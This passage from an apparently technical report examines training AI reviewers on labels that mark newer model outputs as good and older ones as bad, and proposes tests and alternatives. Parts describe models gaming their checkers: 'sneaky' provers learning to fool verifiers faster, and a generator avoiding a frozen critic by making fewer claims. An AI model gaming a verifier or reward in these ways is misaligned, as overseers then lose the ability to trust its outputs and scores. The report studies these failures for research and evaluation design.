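Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers sometimes failed, though not by rejecting everything. Training became unstable when the verifier was very small, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Results were also worse when the prover received the verifier's score only for solutions whose correctness matched its role, helpful or sneaky, and a fixed penalty for all others. The number of steps a sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between the first and third rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the two roles by their distinct styles instead of checking the mathematics, but they did not test this.

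Their loss was pairwise, with a small penalty on the square of each score. The penalty keeps scores centred around zero, which the pairwise comparison alone would not do. Cross-entropy led to much the same behaviour in early experiments, so the balanced correctness labels probably mattered more than the choice of loss.

### Safeguards in adversarial training

VARL takes several other measures to keep its discriminator useful. For the first 20 steps, only the discriminator trains, so that the generator does not learn from random scores. After that, the discriminator trains only when its accuracy on the generator's latest batch is below 80%.

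The 80% threshold protects against a discriminator that is too good at recognising the source. In VARL, such a discriminator would score every model output close to 0, effectively rejecting everything. Under age labels, it would score every output of the current generation close to 1, because those outputs are labelled "accept". The generator would learn almost nothing in either case.

A threshold for age labels would probably have to be lower, since judging by correctness alone gives at most 60% accuracy on age in the running example. But a threshold cannot fix a reviewer that always rejects. That reviewer is right 50% of the time on balanced batches, so it would continue to train on labels that may contain nothing useful for it to learn.

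Mixing stored outputs with recent ones, as VARL does, would also have a different effect under age labels. In VARL, a stored output keeps its label, because an old model output is still a model output. With age labels, a correct answer enters the store as an accept and then counts as a reject for the rest of training, even if the current generator still writes the same answer. An older store can contain more of these contradictions. *Right in the Right Way* reports that its measures reduced but did not eliminate the instability of adversarial training.

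EvoLM, which trains a rubric writer on age-labelled pairs, discards any question on which all eight of the generator's answers receive the same score, and keeps sampling until it has 64 questions with differing scores. Li and colleagues do this because equal scores provide no learning signal. The filter saves computation when some questions are too easy or too hard, but it cannot repair a reviewer that scores everything alike. With such a reviewer, no question would qualify and sampling would never finish. Questions whose scores differ by tiny, meaningless amounts would still pass the filter.

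EvoLM's reward for rubrics, which weights the score margin at 0.7 and the format at 0.3, also gives some protection against a reviewer that rejects everything. A well-formatted rubric that scores every answer 0 gets a reward of 0.30. In the running example, a rubric that scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0 has an average margin of 0.2 and gets 0.44, so training favours it. If the two checkpoints are 78% and 80% correct, the same rubric gets only 0.314. If they are equally accurate, it gets 0.30 on average, and training no longer favours it over the rubric that rejects everything.

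### Making the reviewer prove its objections

*RLAC* (2025) describes a reviewer, called a critic, that objects to every output. The critic names one fault, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program will fail, and an external validator checks it. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the critic gets 0 and the generator gets 1, so the critic gains nothing by objecting to a good output.

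An ablation shows how much the method depends on the validator. The researchers had Qwen3-4B write eight-sentence biographies and measured the share of factual claims that were correct. Training with the real validator raised the share from 61.9% to 81.7%, while training with random decisions in place of the validator's left it at 60.7%. The random-decision run is probably the closest measured parallel to age labels on two equally accurate generations, because those labels are also unrelated to correctness.

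Using the validator takes fewer checks than verifying every claim. In the same setting, RLAC used 48,000 checks, while a method that verified every claim used about 342,000 and reached 77.5%. An age label takes no work to check, but it can't replace the validator because it would mark every objection to an old output as valid, including objections to the 60% of old outputs in the running example that are correct.

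The validator alone isn't enough if the critic stays fixed. In a coding experiment, 42.3% of a frozen critic's proposed tests exposed real errors at first, but only 33.9% did after three rounds, because the generator had learned to avoid the kinds of test the critic proposed. The rate stayed above 39% for a critic that continued to train. The generator's HumanEval score rose from 91.5% before training to 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one.

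On biographies, the generator got around the frozen critic differently, by making fewer claims. The share of correct claims reached 82.5%, slightly higher than with the trained critic. But the average number of correct claims fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8, whereas with the trained critic it rose to 21.6. A reviewer that checks only for reasons to reject can therefore push the generator towards saying as little as possible, even when every rejection is justified.

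### Has this collapse been observed?

The prediction that a reviewer trained on age labels can settle into rejecting everything comes from the loss functions, not from an experiment. EvoLM comes closest to a test, and its rubrics did not collapse this way. They became much better at ranking answers, which would have been impossible if they had scored every answer alike. But EvoLM learns from pairs, so neither a one-sided penalty nor a large archive could have caused the collapse. Its experiments therefore do not show what would happen to a reviewer that scores outputs one at a time and counts each old one as a reject.

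In the nearest observed case, from robotics, Xu and Denil's discriminator classified every attempt as a failure when they set the assumed share of successes too low. Treating every old output as a reject is equivalent to setting that share to zero.

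## How can the label be tested in a real training run, and what can replace it?

A developer can grade a few hundred outputs by hand to measure how often the age label is wrong. They can then run the reviewer on the same outputs to see whether its decisions follow correctness or age.

### Grading a sample from each generation

The questions should resemble those the reviewer will face, and none should come from its training data. Both generations should answer the same questions, and the graders should not know which generation wrote which answer. If 60% of 200 old outputs are correct, the 95% margin of error is

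1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. This applies to one domain. A team that works on mathematics, code and law needs 200 old outputs from each, because a newer generation can be better overall and worse in one domain.

The gap between two generations is harder to measure. If their errors are independent, 200 questions give a margin of error of about 9 points on the difference between 60% and 80%, enough to show that the newer generation is better. For 78% and 80%, the margin is about 8 points, four times the gap, and narrowing it to 2 points would take about 3,200 questions.

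Graders also make mistakes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 web-browsing attempts they both graded, so it is worth having a second person grade part of the sample. At five minutes per output, grading 400 outputs once takes about 33 hours.

### The four acceptance rates

The team then runs the reviewer on the graded outputs and records how often it accepts correct new outputs, wrong new outputs, correct old outputs and wrong old outputs. Suppose the rates are 95%, 70%, 30% and 5%, in that order. In the running example, with 100 outputs from each generation, the reviewer accepts 90 new outputs and 20 old ones, so it matches 170 of the 200 age labels, or 85%. It accepts 94 correct outputs and rejects 44 wrong ones, so it matches 138 of the 200 correctness labels, or 69%, while accepting every output would match 70%.

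The table compares it with four other reviewers on the same outputs.

| Reviewer | Correct, new | Wrong, new | Correct, old | Wrong, old | Right on age | Right on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 70% | 30% | 5% | 85% | 69% |
| Judges correctness well | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 58% | 90% |
| Recognises only age | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 59% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 70% |
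| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 30% |

In the worked example, being correct raises an output's chance of acceptance by 25 percentage points within either generation, while being new raises it by 65 points. The reviewer has learned something about correctness but relies much more on age. It predicts an output's age with 85% accuracy, far above the 60% it could reach by judging correctness alone.

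Pooling the generations would hide much of this. The reviewer accepts 67% of all correct outputs and 27% of all wrong ones, but this 40-point gap arises because correct outputs are more often new. On new outputs alone, it decides correctly on 82 of 100, barely better than the 80 a developer would get right by accepting them all.

Precision is lowest for wrong new outputs, the rarest kind. Among 200 new outputs, only about 40 are wrong, so their 70% acceptance rate has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Halving that margin takes about 165 wrong new outputs, which means grading about 825 new outputs. The four rates also depend on the score cut-off, so the team should record how often a correct output outscores a wrong one from the same generation.

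### Comparing with a reviewer that saw no age labels

A stronger model's mistakes can be more convincing, so a reviewer can accept wrong new outputs more often than wrong old ones even if it never learned from age labels. Li had three language models judge code patches written by 35 versions of a coding agent, each running a different model or configuration. The patches addressed 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses a project's own tests to decide whether a patch works. The judges saw the issue and the patch but could not run the tests.

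One judge accepted 7.5% of the failed patches from one agent and 95.0% of those from another. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' working patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling the stronger agents' working patches from their failed ones. Independent human review of the patches is pending, and the tests contain some errors.

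The team should therefore run the same outputs through a control, such as a reviewer trained only on correctness labels (λ = 0). If the control accepts wrong new outputs 20 points more often than wrong old ones, age labels probably account for only about 45 points of the 65-point gap in the worked example. If the team doesn't have enough correctness labels to train such a reviewer, it can use the original reviewer from before training on age labels as the control.

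Each new generation also needs fresh grades. A common shortcut uses the reviewer's error rates on the old generation to estimate the new one's accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (share of new outputs accepted − old false acceptance rate) / (old correct acceptance rate − old false acceptance rate)

In the worked example, this gives (0.90 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 3.4, an accuracy of 340%. When Li applied the shortcut to 20 pairs of successive agent versions, the average error in the measured improvement rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

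### The same text, presented as old and as new

A reviewer's input may include a model name, a date or a file path with a checkpoint number alongside the answer. To test whether these details affect the score, the team gives the reviewer the same text twice, once with the older generation's details and once with the newer one's. Any consistent difference in score must come from the details, and the remedy is to remove them.

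Reviewers can prefer text labelled as newer even without training on age labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari et al., 2026) asked six language models to choose between two texts, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. For creative writing, the swap changed how often a judge chose the first text by 9 to 71 percentage points, always in favour of the "new" label. Most of the judges never mentioned the dates in their explanations, so reading a reviewer's reasons can't replace the label-swap test. The difference between two model generations is a much weaker cue than 75 years.

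A fuller version of the test varies the true source and the displayed source independently. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using selections of story elements that contained no text by the models being judged. Telling a judge that a selection was its own, rather than another model's, raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The true source had no detectable effect once the selections were matched for quality. An extra run without labels is also useful, because mentioning any source can change the score. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), several models agreed less with statements attributed to a person or a language model than with the same statements unattributed.

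Detecting a small effect takes many repetitions. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gives judges identical documents under six filenames that suggest different authors. After a pilot found that an AI model's name lowered scores by about 0.17 points, the study budgeted 152 requests for each combination of judge, document and filename.

If the reviewer sees only the answer, this check passes automatically. It says nothing about whether the reviewer recognises the older generation's style.

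### A generation the reviewer has never seen

Another check requires the team to plan ahead and keep one generation's outputs out of the reviewer's training data. The team then grades a sample of those outputs and calculates how often the reviewer accepts the correct ones and how often it accepts the wrong ones.

If the reviewer separates correct from incorrect answers about as well as it does for familiar generations, it has probably learned something general about correctness. If it accepts nearly everything, it may have learned to recognise the specific older generations it trained on. If it rejects nearly everything, including correct answers, it may accept only the newest generation's style. Żołna and colleagues' robot discriminator failed similarly, classifying new human demonstrations as the robot's work.

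Correctness labels can produce a reviewer that passes this kind of check. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own mathematics solutions, then tested them on a different model's solutions. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. However, training the larger model only to solve problems raised its accuracy as a judge to 68.8%, so training it as a reviewer added little.

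### Correct old outputs in the newer style

To measure the effect of style, the team can have another model rewrite correct old answers in the newer generation's style. If the reviewer accepts 30% of the originals and 90% of the rewrites, style seems to explain most of the rejections, though some of the difference could come from the rewriting model fixing spelling mistakes or making explanations clearer.

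Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for such side effects by rewriting twice. Applied to model generations, their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the old answer in the newer style.
2. Rewrite the result back into the older style.
3. Compare the reviewer's scores for the two rewrites and ignore its score for the original.

Both versions have been through the rewriting model, so its usual side effects largely cancel out. Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should not affect a reward model's score, but comparing originals with single rewrites suggested that it did, because the rewriting model had also corrected the typos. With double rewrites, the estimated effect stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

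The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions. This assumption fails if the rewriting model tends to add mistakes when it imitates the older style, so the team should check that both versions are still correct.

A higher score for the newer style means the reviewer rewards style. Equal scores are weaker evidence that it does not, because rewriting often leaves traces of the original style, and the reviewer might be using a difference that the rewriting instructions did not mention.

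### V-STaR: keeping old outputs with their correctness labels

If these tests show that the reviewer relies on age, the team can keep the old outputs and change their labels. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator and a reviewer on mathematics and coding problems over three rounds. In each round, the generator wrote 16 solutions to every training problem, and a known answer or a set of tests determined which were correct. The method added the correct solutions to the generator's training data and all the solutions, with their correctness labels, to the reviewer's. Those labels never changed.

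After the last round, Hosseini and colleagues trained the reviewer with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. A correct solution from the first round could therefore be preferred over a wrong one from the third, whereas an age label would rank the third-round solution higher.

When the reviewer chose the best of 64 solutions at test time, accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in coding than with earlier self-improvement and reviewing methods. The method also outperformed a version that wrote all 48 solutions per problem in one round. That comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping old outputs, because the repeated rounds also produced a different generator. On the coding benchmark MBPP, a fourth round added only 0.3 points.

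Later work puts more emphasis on fresh outputs. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) warns that a reviewer trained on poor samples from a fixed generator can overfit to them. In *$V_1$* (2026), a model that learned to review solutions from its current training step did better on every coding benchmark than one that learned from solutions written before training began. Neither model combined old and fresh solutions, so the result doesn't show that a team should discard the old ones.

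Chen and colleagues trained the reviewer only on the current model's solutions, half of them correct and half wrong. When they alternated this with ordinary problem-solving training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for problem-solving training alone. The extra training requires more computation.

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a frozen reviewer comments on the generator's answer, the generator revises it, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A flawed reviewer can still give bad advice, but the generator gets no reward for writing answers the reviewer rates highly.

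All these methods need a way to check answers. Once tests or reference answers exist, checking solutions against them takes little compute, so most of the compute goes to generating the solutions.

### Pairs in which a check confirms the improvement

A team that prefers to compare generations can keep only the pairs in which a check confirms that the newer answer is better. In the running example with independent errors, this keeps 32 of every 100 pairs and drops the ties and the 12 pairs in which only the older answer is correct. Temporal Self-Rewarding filters its pairs similarly but uses the model's own grades.

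Filtering out the wrongly labelled pairs still lets a reviewer get every pair right just by recognising the newer model's style, because the newer answer is better in all 32 remaining pairs. Keeping the other 12 pairs, with the older answer labelled as better, lowers that reviewer's accuracy to 73%. Using 12 pairs of each kind lowers it to 50% but discards 20 valid pairs. Pairs of correct and wrong answers from the same model generation are a better source of extra data, because recognising the generation does not help the reviewer choose between them.

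Verified pairs take more work to collect as models improve, because each question requires two checks and more of the pairs are ties. Sampling several answers to the hardest questions, as V-STaR does with all its problems, yields more usable pairs.

### Correcting age labels with a small graded sample

If a team can grade only a few outputs, it can use them to correct the average over a much larger age-labelled set. This is called prediction-powered inference:

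corrected average = average of the cheap label over all outputs + average of (true label − cheap label) over the graded sample

A reviewer's loss is also an average, so it can be corrected in the same way. The corrected loss is the average age loss over all outputs, plus the average of the correctness loss minus the age loss over the graded sample. In the worked example, the reviewer disagrees with 15% of the age labels and 31% of the correctness labels. In a representative graded sample, the difference would be 16 points, and adding this to 15% gives the true error rate of 31%.

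This method only requires the graded outputs to be a random sample of the whole set. Unlike the positive-unlabelled correction, it does not assume that correct answers look alike across generations. But a reviewer trained on the corrected loss could memorise the graded sample if it is small, so the team needs separate graded outputs for testing.

The age labels add very little information to the grades. At best, they multiply the effective number of grades by 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the age label and the true label. In the running example, with equal numbers of old and new outputs, ρ is about 0.22, so 100 grades with age labels estimate the share of correct outputs about as precisely as 105 grades without them. If all the outputs are old, they all have the same age label, so the gain is zero.

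Li's results suggest that better inexpensive labels also have limits. On a set of web-browsing tasks, adding judges' verdicts made each grade as useful, on average, as 1.64 grades alone for estimating one agent's success rate, but only 1.30 for comparing two agents. For coding agents, with 80 graded tasks, the verdicts narrowed the margin of error on a comparison by only 5%. These experiments measured agents' performance and did not train a reviewer.

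### Tasks without ground truth

Some tasks have correct answers but no automatic check. For mathematical proofs, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a gradual move from human labels to automated ones. The reviewer first wrote several analyses of each proof to help human graders find errors. Later, the system also checked whether the reported errors were real, which is easier than finding them. It labelled a proof correct if no valid objection remained. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely.

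*ScalePRM* (2025) also works without reference answers. One model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a larger model checks them step by step. Both methods replace human work with many model calls per problem and can pass the checking model's mistakes on to the new reviewer. Chen and Pan's image reviewer became less reliable when they retrained it on its own labels, so a team should keep grading a small sample by hand.

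A single model's verdict is a weaker substitute. In Li's coding experiment, the three judges accepted 40% to 66% of the typical agent's failed patches. On average, they also overstated the improvement from one version to the next by 2.8 points. One update lowered the test score by 0.4 points, but two judges rated it as a gain of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Using such a judge to confirm that newer answers are better could bring back part of the bias the team was trying to remove.

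For essays and advice, readers can compare old and new answers to the same prompt without knowing which is which. With 200 such comparisons, a team can estimate how often readers prefer the newer answer to within about 7 percentage points. It can then train the reviewer on the readers' choices, or keep age labels only for the kinds of prompt where readers nearly always prefer the newer answer. Swapping the source details and rewriting the style require no judgement of quality, so a team can run both checks before it recruits readers.
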